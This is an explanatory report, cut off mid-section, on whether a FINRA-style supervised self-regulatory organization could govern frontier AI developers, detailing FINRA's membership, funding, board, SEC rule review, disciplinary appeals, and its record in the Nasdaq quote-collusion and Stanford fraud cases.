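# Supervised self-regulatory organizations as a model for governing frontier AI

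## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is

A supervised self-regulatory organization, or supervised SRO, is a private body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA and pay for it. FINRA writes rules for them and fines those that break the rules, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has final authority over both the rules and the fines. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article reprinted by Claims Journal, that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing a plan for a regulator of the most capable AI systems, modeled on FINRA. According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

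The plan followed a month of improvised government intervention. In June the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to switch off two of its models for a time, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the new regulator would run, who would fund it or what role the SEC would play, and these questions remain open. On October 4 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that it has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, so its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Clayton may let the industry set up an SRO for safety and security standards, according to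 Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). It is uncertain whether the White House has settled on that idea.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so drafters look for a number, often the amount of computation used to train the model. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which by his count only a handful of models on the market exceeded in mid-2026. He concedes that this figure measures the size of the training run and not what the model can do.

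Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior before its developer releases or uses it. Testers might check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does this work. It also helps develop standards and assesses the capabilities of foreign adversaries' AI. According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, CAISI deals largely with national-security risks and works through voluntary agreements with developers, which they can decline.

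### The parts, and what each is meant to prevent

A supervised SRO has six features: legal authority, mandatory membership, industry funding, a board that mixes industry and public members, a supervisor that can block its rules, and an appeals process that ends in federal court.

Legal authority comes first because the rest depends on it. A statute gives the SRO's rules the force of law over its members, so the SRO can punish breaches. FINRA's sanctions range from fines and restitution to a permanent bar from the business. The statute can also protect members from suits under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Rival firms otherwise risk such a suit if they agree among themselves how long to hold back a product. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA can coordinate standards of conduct among its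 members without that risk because Congress wrote the arrangement into law.

Mandatory membership is the answer to free riding. Suppose that several AI companies would all prefer a world in which everybody tests a new model for three months. Each would still do better by testing for one month while the others take three, because it would reach customers sooner. Since they all have this incentive, they all test less. In Thomas's reading, this is why Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, citing the pace of its competitors, and why OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. If the law forbids a firm to operate outside the SRO, the firm can no longer undercut the rest in this way. In finance, a company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose among stock exchanges with different rules, but a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or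 for itself) has only FINRA. A competitor outside the SRO, such as a foreign developer, can still undercut its members, so who must join matters as much as the rules do.

Industry funding addresses a regulator's lack of money and expertise. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, and all of it comes from the industry. For AI, the pressing cost is salaries. Thomas takes roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Fees also mean that the regulator does not have to compete for appropriations every year. The drawback is that the regulator depends for its funding on the firms it is supposed to discipline. A regulator that spends the fines it collects also has a reason to collect more. FINRA's board decides how to use the money from fines, and at its March 2026 meeting it approved the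 allocation of the previous year's fines. Critics see this practice as a conflict of interest.

The mixed board is meant to prevent capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates, or the largest of them. This can happen without corruption, because the firms hold the technical information, employ the people the regulator would like to hire, may later hire its staff, and closely study rules that the public never reads. The resulting rules may be too soft, or they may be rules that large firms can easily meet but small ones cannot. The second problem is harder to spot because the rules look rigorous. Public governors, who are board members with no material business tie to the industry, are meant to resist both problems. Industry governors bring knowledge of the business.

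How much protection this gives depends on who has the majority, and FINRA is trying to change its own. Its board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page shows a filing to amend the by-laws, with a notice dated November 10, 2026. The details come from a small news site, Bureaucracy Times, whose *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The public share of the two groups' combined seats would fall to between 41.7 and 47.4 percent. The public majority dates from 1996, when the SEC found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had exercised undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which then owned the market. FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict that led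 to the public majority, and that its professional staff, its independent adjudicators and the SEC still protect its independence. The sale does seem to have removed that conflict, but a more general one would remain, because the member firms would both fund the body that punishes them and hold most of the votes on its board.

The supervisor is the government agency that approves the SRO's rules and reviews its decisions. If the board approves a rule that favors its members, the supervisor can reject the rule or send it back for revision, which lawyers call remand. American constitutional law requires some such control over private bodies that wield public power. Supervisors' powers vary. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the body that sets standards for the power grid, can order that body to write a standard on a given matter but,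 Thomas observes, cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The power to block rules also does little good if nobody reads the rules submitted, and SEC commissioners already struggle to keep up with rule changes from the financial SROs.

Members can appeal a penalty within the SRO, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court. Appeals protect them from arbitrary punishment, since a private body that can close a firm down might use that power badly or against a troublesome competitor. The protection is incomplete because people under investigation by FINRA lack the safeguards against self-incrimination that they would have against the government. Thomas, who favors the model, counts this among the flaws that a new statute should fix.

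These parts do not work well separately. Without a supervisor or public governors, compulsory membership and binding rules would amount to a cartel with the power to enforce its own rules. If nobody had to join, the supervisor would have little to oversee.

### Between a voluntary body and an agency

The AI industry already has a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry-supported non-profit. Its *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. As of April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" and proposes that a new agency recognize it as a full SRO. It lacks legal authority,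 compulsory membership and government oversight, so it can identify good practice and spread it among willing firms, but it can't compel a firm that decides good practice costs too much. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, but it is also voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

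At the other end, an agency regulates the industry directly, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with drugs. Drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework that the FDA sets, and the FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale. Companies can comment on the rules and lobby over them, but they have no vote. Hatheway argues that AI falls short of this standard because it has no equivalent requirement for independent verification.

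The line between an agency and an SRO is not sharp. The European Union's AI Act is direct regulation, yet it leaves the technical standards to private bodies composed mostly of industry participants. Thomas also admits that Congress could in principle give an ordinary agency every advantage of an SRO, including high salaries, industry fees and freedom from the usual rulemaking timetable. He argues that Congress has never given an agency all of these advantages together but has repeatedly done so for SROs. This is a fairly strong claim about legislative habit, though agencies have had some of the advantages separately. The FDA, for example, has charged drug companies fees since the 1990s. Someone who thinks Congress could break this habit for AI has much less reason to want an SRO.

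### The case for the model and the case against it

Supporters of the model first point to the industry's expertise. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Thomas argues that, because of this situation, a regulator must involve people from the industry in drafting rules. Hatheway concludes that testing needs to be independent of the industry, since the only people now able to check the companies work for them. Both accept that the firms hold the expertise, but they disagree about whether a regulator can draw on it without also taking on the firms' interests.

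The arguments about pay and cost are simpler, because the industry funds the SRO instead of the taxpayer and can spend more. The advantage in speed is more doubtful. An SRO can change minor rules at once and major ones in months, while a legislature may need years, but the ability to act quickly doesn't give an SRO a reason to. Thomas himself expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. To prevent this, he proposes a supervisor that can credibly threaten to write the rules itself.

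One objection to SROs is that the industry can capture them. Thomas replies that every form of regulation suffers from capture and that technology companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying. This is fair but doesn't settle much, because an agency has to be captured over time before the industry gets a say in its decisions, whereas an SRO gives the industry seats on the first day. An SRO's safeguards therefore have to work from the start. The SEC has reviewed the model more than once and concluded that its advantages outweigh the risks of capture and protectionism. That conclusion deserves some weight, but perhaps not full weight, because the SEC would have to take on FINRA's work if it decided otherwise.

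FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas points out that a fraudster such as Bernie Madoff could hide among them. An AI SRO might have only a dozen members, so the public and the supervisor could watch them closely. But each would also be rich and influential, and would have far more sway over the SRO than any one broker has over FINRA.

Critics also fear barriers to entry, because established firms could write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among small brokers, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance adds little to that. His argument is a good one about the cost of compliance, but it applies less to delay or to where the membership threshold is set. He agrees that incumbents would have an interest in bending the threshold to their advantage.

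The remaining objection is weak accountability. Neither voters nor the president can remove an SRO's board. Thomas counts this as a merit now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, because a private board may be the only part of the system whose leadership does not change with an election. Anyone who wants elected officials to answer for AI policy will see it as a defect. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, draws on financial regulation to argue that SROs can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

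Congress and the British Parliament have tried this model, or something close to it, in several industries, so these disputes can be examined through real cases. Two of the bodies described below only partly fit the model. The nuclear operators' institute has no government supervisor, and the SEC appoints the entire board of the auditing body, so auditors do not govern themselves.

| Body | Whom or what it covers | Supervisor | Began |
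|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | US brokers | Securities and Exchange Commission | 2007; its predecessor in 1939 |
| National Futures Association | US futures and derivatives firms | Commodity Futures Trading Commission | 1982 |
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Reliability of the power grid | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, in the US | 1968 as a voluntary body; under supervision since 2006 |
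| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | US thoroughbred racing | Federal Trade Commission | 2020; first rules in force in 2022 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | US nuclear plant operators | None; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the plants directly | 1979 |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Auditors of companies listed in the US | Securities and Exchange Commission | 2003 |
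| Self-regulating organisations under the Financial Services Act 1986 | British investment firms | Securities and Investments Board, a private company with public powers | 1988 |

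## Brokers: how FINRA and the SEC share power

FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a statute that has moved power towards the SEC in stages. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created the SEC, left the stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door that he hoped would never be needed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalls the remark in an essay on proposals for an AI regulator. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the approach to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly rather than on an exchange. The act let dealers form an association, register it with the SEC and discipline its members, which led to the creation of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

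Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more authority over the private bodies. The SEC began to approve or review more of their rules and penalties, and it gained more power to change the rules itself. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Firms that belonged to both no longer had to satisfy two regulators.

The Cato Institute calls this shift federalization and sees a dilemma in it. A private regulator under loose government control wields public power without answering to the public, but tight control brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. This seems generally right, but the controls in the Exchange Act are uneven. The Act gives the SEC wide powers over FINRA's rules and penalties but sets very few conditions on who sits on FINRA's board.

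### Why a broker cannot opt out

A firm that trades securities as a business must first register with the SEC. Under Section 15(b)(8) of the Exchange Act (*Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* in the U.S. Code), it must also belong to a registered securities association unless it trades only on an exchange of which it is a member or the SEC exempts it. FINRA is the only such association for ordinary brokers, so a firm that dislikes its rules must qualify for an exception or leave the business. For the same reason, expulsion from FINRA usually closes a firm.

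Membership was not always compulsory. The Maloney Act encouraged dealers to join by letting the association forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the general public, a provision that remains in section 15A of the Exchange Act. Dealers who stayed out lost the trade discount, and for some years the SEC supervised them directly. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, after it had seen a government regulator and a private one work side by side in the same industry.

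Under section 15A, any registered broker may join FINRA unless it has a disqualifying record. If FINRA refuses a firm, the SEC can order it to admit the firm because the refusal had no proper grounds or burdened competition unnecessarily. FINRA's rules may not fix commissions or minimum profits, or discriminate unfairly between dealers. Without such limits, compulsory membership would let established brokers decide who may compete with them.

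FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, down from 3,394 in 2021, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth*. In 2025, 98 firms entered the business and 163 left. These figures cannot show whether FINRA's rules drive small firms out, since firms also close because they merge or lose money. The industry as a whole was growing, with revenue of $776.8 billion in 2025. More than 630,000 people are registered to work for member firms, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

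### Fees, surpluses and fines

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million. Of this, $1,089 million comes from regulatory fees, which firms pay on their gross income, their number of registered representatives, and their trades. User fees for services such as qualification exams, registration and the review of advertisements bring in $420 million. The remaining $114 million comes from contracts with other regulators. Several stock exchanges, including Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, pay FINRA to carry out some of their regulatory duties.

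Regulatory fees are a small burden on firms. After rebates, they came to $991 million in 2025, or about 13 cents for every $100 of industry revenue. Section 15A requires FINRA's charges to be reasonable and equitably divided, and section 19 requires FINRA to file every new fee with the SEC.

Since the largest fees rise with revenue and trading, FINRA earns more in a boom, whether or not brokers behave worse. It collected more than it expected in 2024 and 2025 and returned $150 million to its members, $100 million of that in March 2026. It still expects to add $165 million to its reserves in 2026. Over the same period it cut its budgeted operating expenses by about 10 percent, to $1,224 million, and its budgeted workforce from 4,382 to 3,812. FINRA attributes the savings to a reorganization, better technology and voluntary buyouts. A smaller staff does not prove that oversight has weakened,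 but FINRA could evidently have afforded a larger one. The board that decided on staffing and rebates includes ten governors from the industry that received the rebates.

FINRA restricts how it spends the money it collects in fines. In 2025 it imposed $74.2 million in fines, less than 5 percent of its operating revenue. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists four permitted uses: projects that improve oversight or compliance, education and training, projects needed to meet new legal requirements, and topping up depleted reserves. The board or its finance committee must approve each use. In 2025, $27.7 million of the eligible spending went on systems for examinations, investigations and discipline, and $19.3 million on market monitoring. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, and it does not base pay on them.

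These safeguards address the direct conflict of interest, in which an official fines a firm to protect his own salary or department, but they do less about the indirect one. Eligible spending came to $84.9 million in 2025, more than the fines could cover, so FINRA paid the difference from reserves and its operating surplus. If it had collected less in fines, it would have had to find more money elsewhere or postpone projects. That could put pressure on an organization with a tight budget, though probably not much on one with a large surplus.

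### Who sits on the board

According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members, including the chief executive and ten industry governors. Public governors fill the remaining 11 to 14 seats. Thomas counted 12 public governors in July 2026, while FINRA describes a board of 22 with 11. On a board of 22, the public governors outnumber the industry governors but hold only half the votes, so the chief executive can decide a split between the two groups.

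Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Small firms choose three, large firms three and mid-size firms one, which keeps the biggest brokers from filling every industry seat. A candidate whom FINRA has not nominated can get on the ballot by collecting enough petitions from firms. The board fills the other three industry seats, which are reserved for particular lines of business. Elected governors serve three-year terms and generally may not serve more than two in a row.

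The board also appoints the public governors, so neither the SEC nor investors choose them. The ban on material business ties to the industry excludes obvious conflicts, but public governors can still owe their appointment partly to the votes of industry governors. The board's chair can also come from the industry. Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, has been chair since 2025, and large firms reelected him as a governor in July 2026 (FINRA, 2026).

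Congress did not require a public majority. Section 15A requires "a fair representation" of members in the choice of directors, and at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue securities. FINRA's by-laws determine whether the public gets more seats than that. FINRA can propose to change its by-laws in the same way as any other rule, and the proposal for an industry majority came before the SEC this way in November 2026.

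### How a rule becomes binding

FINRA's staff usually draft a rule and consult committees that include member firms. FINRA asks members, investors and other interested parties for comments, and its board then votes on whether to send the proposal to the SEC. The board approved five proposals at its first meeting of 2026, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative*. One would shorten the wait before retaking an exam, and another would let FINRA deliver its regulatory requests electronically. No statute sets a deadline for this stage, so FINRA can take as long as it wants over a draft.

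Section 19 of the Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, requires FINRA to file the text of a proposed rule with the SEC, along with a statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC has seven business days to reject a filing that does not follow the required form, or 21 days if the filing is unusually long and either complex or novel. Otherwise, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comment.

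The notice of the by-law change is dated November 10, 2026. If the Federal Register published it that day, the SEC would have 45 days, until December 25, to approve the change, disapprove it or open formal proceedings on whether to disapprove it. The SEC could extend this deadline by another 45 days, to February 8, 2027, if it published its reasons for needing longer or if FINRA agreed.

If the SEC opened proceedings, it would have to tell FINRA what grounds for disapproval it was considering and offer a hearing. It would then have until the 180th day, May 9, 2027, to make a final decision. On the same conditions as before, it could extend that deadline by up to 60 days, to the 240th day, July 8. These dates would be later if the Federal Register published the notice after November 10.

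At the other extreme, the SEC needs good cause to approve a rule within 30 days of publication. A contested rule can therefore take eight times as long as an easy one, not counting the months of drafting. The Act also prevents the SEC from postponing the start of the review period. If FINRA posts the notice on its website, the SEC must send it to the Federal Register within 15 days. If the SEC misses that deadline, the review period is counted from the date of the website posting.

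If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule takes effect as though the SEC had approved it. Congress added this default in 2010. It protects FINRA and its members when the SEC would rather not decide, but it also means that a rule can bind every broker in the country without any public official having voted for it. That is in tension with the constitutional requirement that a private regulator remain under government control. The SEC can avoid this outcome by acting in time, but it might not if it is overworked and has many complicated filings to review.

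The legal test favors the SRO too. The SEC must approve a rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act and the regulations under it, and must disapprove the rule if it cannot make that finding. It may not reject a rule simply because it would have written a better one. In the case of the by-laws, a board with an industry majority would still have far more than the one outside director that section 15A requires. The SEC could try to refuse on the broader ground that an association's rules must protect investors and the public interest, but it would then have to explain why that general language requires a public majority when Congress required so much less in the provision on directors.

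A rule takes effect on filing, without the usual wait, if it interprets an existing rule, sets a fee or concerns only the SRO's administration. The SEC can add other categories. Including fees is a little surprising, since a fee can hurt a small firm more than many rules of conduct. After filing, the SEC has 60 days to suspend the rule and start formal proceedings, but a suspension does not undo what happened while the rule was in force. The SEC can also put a rule into effect at once to protect investors or keep markets orderly.

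All these procedures begin with a proposal from FINRA, but the SEC can act without one. Section 19(c) allows it to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. It must publish the new text and its reasons, accept written comments and let people argue their case in person. The amended text is still legally FINRA's rule, not the SEC's. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses this power. Even so, FINRA may change a draft because it knows that the SEC could rewrite the rule. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC has also shaped the conduct of SROs through informal pressure. Such pressure is harder for outsiders to follow than a formal amendment, which leaves a public record of who wanted what.

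### From an examination to the court of appeals

FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025, reaching about three in ten of them. It chooses firms according to risk, so it examines some far more often than others. It also carried out more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. Staff can settle many problems informally. FINRA says they referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

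During an investigation, FINRA can require members and their employees to hand over documents and testify. On May 28, 2026, in a FINRA disciplinary case, the SEC held that FINRA can still compel testimony after sending a Wells notice, which warns a person that staff intend to recommend charges. Soto and Bustillo (2026), in *How Wells Notice Ruling Signals Future Of SEC Enforcement*, read the opinion as a sign of how the current SEC will run its own investigations.

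If FINRA staff want a penalty, they can offer to settle before they file a complaint. SG Americas Securities, a New York firm, accepted such a settlement on November 4, 2025, agreeing to a censure and a $90,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings (FINRA, 2026). A firm that settles this way gives up its right to a hearing and an appeal. This saves both sides time, but it means that nobody outside FINRA tests the evidence.

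A broker who refuses to settle goes before a hearing panel, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The loser can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which has members from inside and outside the industry. Its new members in January 2026 were a Rutgers law professor, a retiree from outside the industry and an executive from a trading firm, all with four-year terms, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025).

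John Saad's case went through every later stage, some of them several times. In 2006 Saad, who worked for a brokerage in Atlanta, forged receipts to claim expenses for a business trip to Memphis that he had never taken. The money was his employer's, not a customer's, and the employer fired him. A FINRA hearing panel barred him from the industry for life. The National Adjudicatory Council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC upheld it in 2010.

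Saad then went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2013 the court sent the case back because the SEC had not properly considered facts in his favor, including his severe stress and his dismissal before FINRA became involved. The SEC upheld the bar again in 2015. In 2017 the court sent the case back again and asked whether the bar was a remedy or a punishment, since the Supreme Court had just ruled on that distinction in another case. The SEC answered in 2019 that the bar protected investors, and the court let it stand in 2020.

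Saad got a careful review, but it took 14 years from the false claim to the last judgment. An appeal to the SEC does not suspend a penalty unless the SEC orders otherwise, so a barred broker can spend years out of the industry while he contests the bar.

The reviewers have different powers:

| Stage | Who decides | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | FINRA and the accused firm or person | Agree on findings and penalties |
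| Hearing panel | A FINRA hearing officer and, normally, two industry panelists | Dismiss the charges, or find a violation and set the penalty |
| National Adjudicatory Council | Members from inside and outside the industry | Uphold, reverse, reduce or increase, or order a new hearing |
| SEC | The commissioners | Uphold, reduce or cancel, or return the case to FINRA; it cannot increase the penalty |
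| Federal court of appeals | Judges | Uphold, modify or set aside the SEC's order, or return the case to the SEC |

An accused person has 30 days to ask the SEC for review, and the SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. The SEC must decide whether the conduct took place, whether it broke the rules and whether FINRA applied those rules consistently with the Exchange Act. If it cannot make these findings, it must cancel the penalty. It can also lower a penalty that is "excessive or oppressive" or that burdens competition unnecessarily. It can't raise a penalty on review, but if it thinks FINRA was too lenient, it can bring its own case against the broker.

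Section 25 of the Act then gives the loser 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The court must accept the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so a broker's best chance is usually to show a legal error or a gap in the SEC's reasoning, as in Saad's case. Corso (2026), in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, reported that another broker had asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through in-house proceedings. He argued that it would have been futile to put his constitutional arguments to the SEC first. In a case involving Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

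Most of the people and firms that FINRA penalizes never get this far. FINRA's *Key Statistics* counts 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, down from 808 in 2020. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of individuals it suspended fell from 354 to 235, and the number of firms it expelled fell from four to one. In 2025 it also barred 187 individuals and suspended four firms. Restitution to customers fell from $24.0 million to $17.1 million, and the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, according to an analysis reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). These declines could reflect better conduct, more informal settlements or softer enforcement, and the counts alone are not enough to determine which. But FINRA's severest penalties clearly fall mainly on individuals, while a brokerage can usually pay its fine and stay in business.

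### What the SEC can do to FINRA

FINRA must by law obey the Exchange Act and its own rules, and enforce them against its members unless it has a reasonable justification for not doing so. If the SEC finds after a hearing that FINRA has failed in this duty, it can use section 19(h) to censure FINRA, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke its registration. The SEC can also remove or censure a FINRA officer or director who willfully broke the law, willfully abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. It also examines FINRA's budget, governance, pay and regulatory work, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks how well the SEC does this.

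Revoking FINRA's registration is the harshest of these powers and probably the least usable. More than 3,000 firms must belong to a registered association to trade, and FINRA is the only one they can join. The SEC would have to exempt them all and supervise them itself, or find a replacement for FINRA first. It can more credibly threaten to remove particular officials or restrict particular activities, because the rest of FINRA could keep working.

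## FINRA's record as a watchdog

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to enforce its own rules and the securities laws. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. This is probably the clearest documented case of capture at an American SRO. It was discovered because two academics noticed that certain prices were missing.

### The missing prices on Nasdaq

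Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, known as market makers, each quoted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to small investors, who usually had to trade at those prices. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and an average of eleven competed in each stock, so one would expect at least one of them to narrow the spread on a popular stock to an eighth, or 12.5 cents.

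Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price that ended in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every dealer quotes only in quarters, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread were an eighth. Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding implicitly, keeping prices apart without making an agreement. Their evidence was indirect because they had only the quotes, not records of any conversations between dealers.

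Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The costs of dealing can hardly have halved overnight, so the dealers could evidently have quoted better prices earlier. The publicity may not have been the only cause of the change, because NASD officials had met market makers at the bank Bear Stearns on May 24 and urged them to narrow their spreads.

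Another paper with nearly the same title, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, disputes the charge of collusion. It attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer who matches the best price on the market. Dealers then have little reason to improve their quotes, because doing so wins them little extra business. This could well explain why spreads were wide, but it is a weaker explanation of why dealers telephoned each other to complain about narrow ones.

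The evidence of those calls comes from the SEC (1996), which obtained thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. Traders testified to an unwritten rule that dealers whose own buying and selling prices for a stock were at least 75 cents apart should quote it only in quarters of a dollar (even eighths). More than 80 percent of the domestic stocks that the SEC examined fitted the rule. Dealers who broke it received harassing calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, and about 85 percent of their quotes beat the best price on Nasdaq. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC thought that investors had been harmed even without one.

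### What the NASD knew and whom it pursued

The NASD had heard about the practice by June 1990, when its Trading Committee discussed why Nasdaq's spreads were wider than those on the New York Stock Exchange. One member called it an "ethic" not to close the spreads, and two others said that dealers who did could expect telephone calls. The committee, which consisted largely of market makers, left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive described the missing quotes and the peer pressure in a memo to management, and recommended that the NASD protect dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not investigate. When the academic study appeared, the NASD denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the findings. At least one of its contracts with outside economists let it block publication by paying $1,000.

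Meanwhile, the NASD was strict with the firms that the market makers disliked. Its Small Order Execution System filled small orders automatically at the dealers' quoted prices, and some brokerages used it heavily on behalf of active customers. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations on the system and gave these brokerages special examinations. In New York, committees drawn largely from market-making firms delayed applications from newcomers who were likely to use the system, or attached conditions that the NASD's rules did not allow.

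These brokerages made several thousand complaints that market makers were refusing to honor their own quotes, but an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints. Between 1991 and 1994, the NASD brought only six formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest brokers. In 1995, while the SEC was investigating, the NASD brought 13.

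The SEC had also missed the problem. In 1963 its study of the market had described dealers who "held hands" instead of competing, and in early 1994 it temporarily approved NASD rules that limited the use of the small-order system. It opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, after the academic study, several lawsuits and considerable press coverage. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct. Its power to review rules was of little use because the dealers' pricing convention was unwritten and the NASD never had to file it.

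Before 1996 the NASD's by-laws guaranteed its member firms a majority on the board. Local committees of industry members decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case and then judged it. A panel led by former senator Warren Rudman, which the NASD had appointed in November 1994, recommended separating the regulator from the market. The NASD moved each into its own subsidiary, with equal numbers of industry and outside directors, and gave the parent company's board a non-industry majority. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) temporarily approved the plan for dividing the NASD's powers on April 11, one day after the NASD filed it. In the settlement that August, the NASD also agreed to end the committees' veto over cases and committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

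The remedy that dealt most directly with prices was a set of order-handling rules that did not depend on the NASD's board. Nasdaq agreed to the rules after the SEC's investigation, and they took effect in stages from January 1997 (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Their most important provision brought the prices that dealers offered on private networks such as Instinet into Nasdaq's public best price, so dealers could no longer privately offer professionals a better price than the public got.

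### Stanford: a fraud that examiners had been told about

In 2009 a committee of FINRA's public governors examined why FINRA's staff had missed two enormous frauds. The *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) is very blunt for an organization's account of its own failures. The committee relied on examination files and 60 interviews with FINRA staff, but did not interview anyone at the SEC.

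Allen Stanford, a Texas financier convicted in 2012, owned a brokerage in Houston and a bank in Antigua. The brokerage sold the bank's certificates of deposit, which are normally safe, fixed-term savings. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD received credible warnings about them from at least five sources. One, an anonymous insider, wrote in September 2003 that Stanford was running a "massive Ponzi scheme", in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. An analyst in Washington, who had learned in training that certificates of deposit were generally not securities, concluded that the NASD had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC. Nobody in the Dallas office, which examined the brokerage, saw the letter until 2009.

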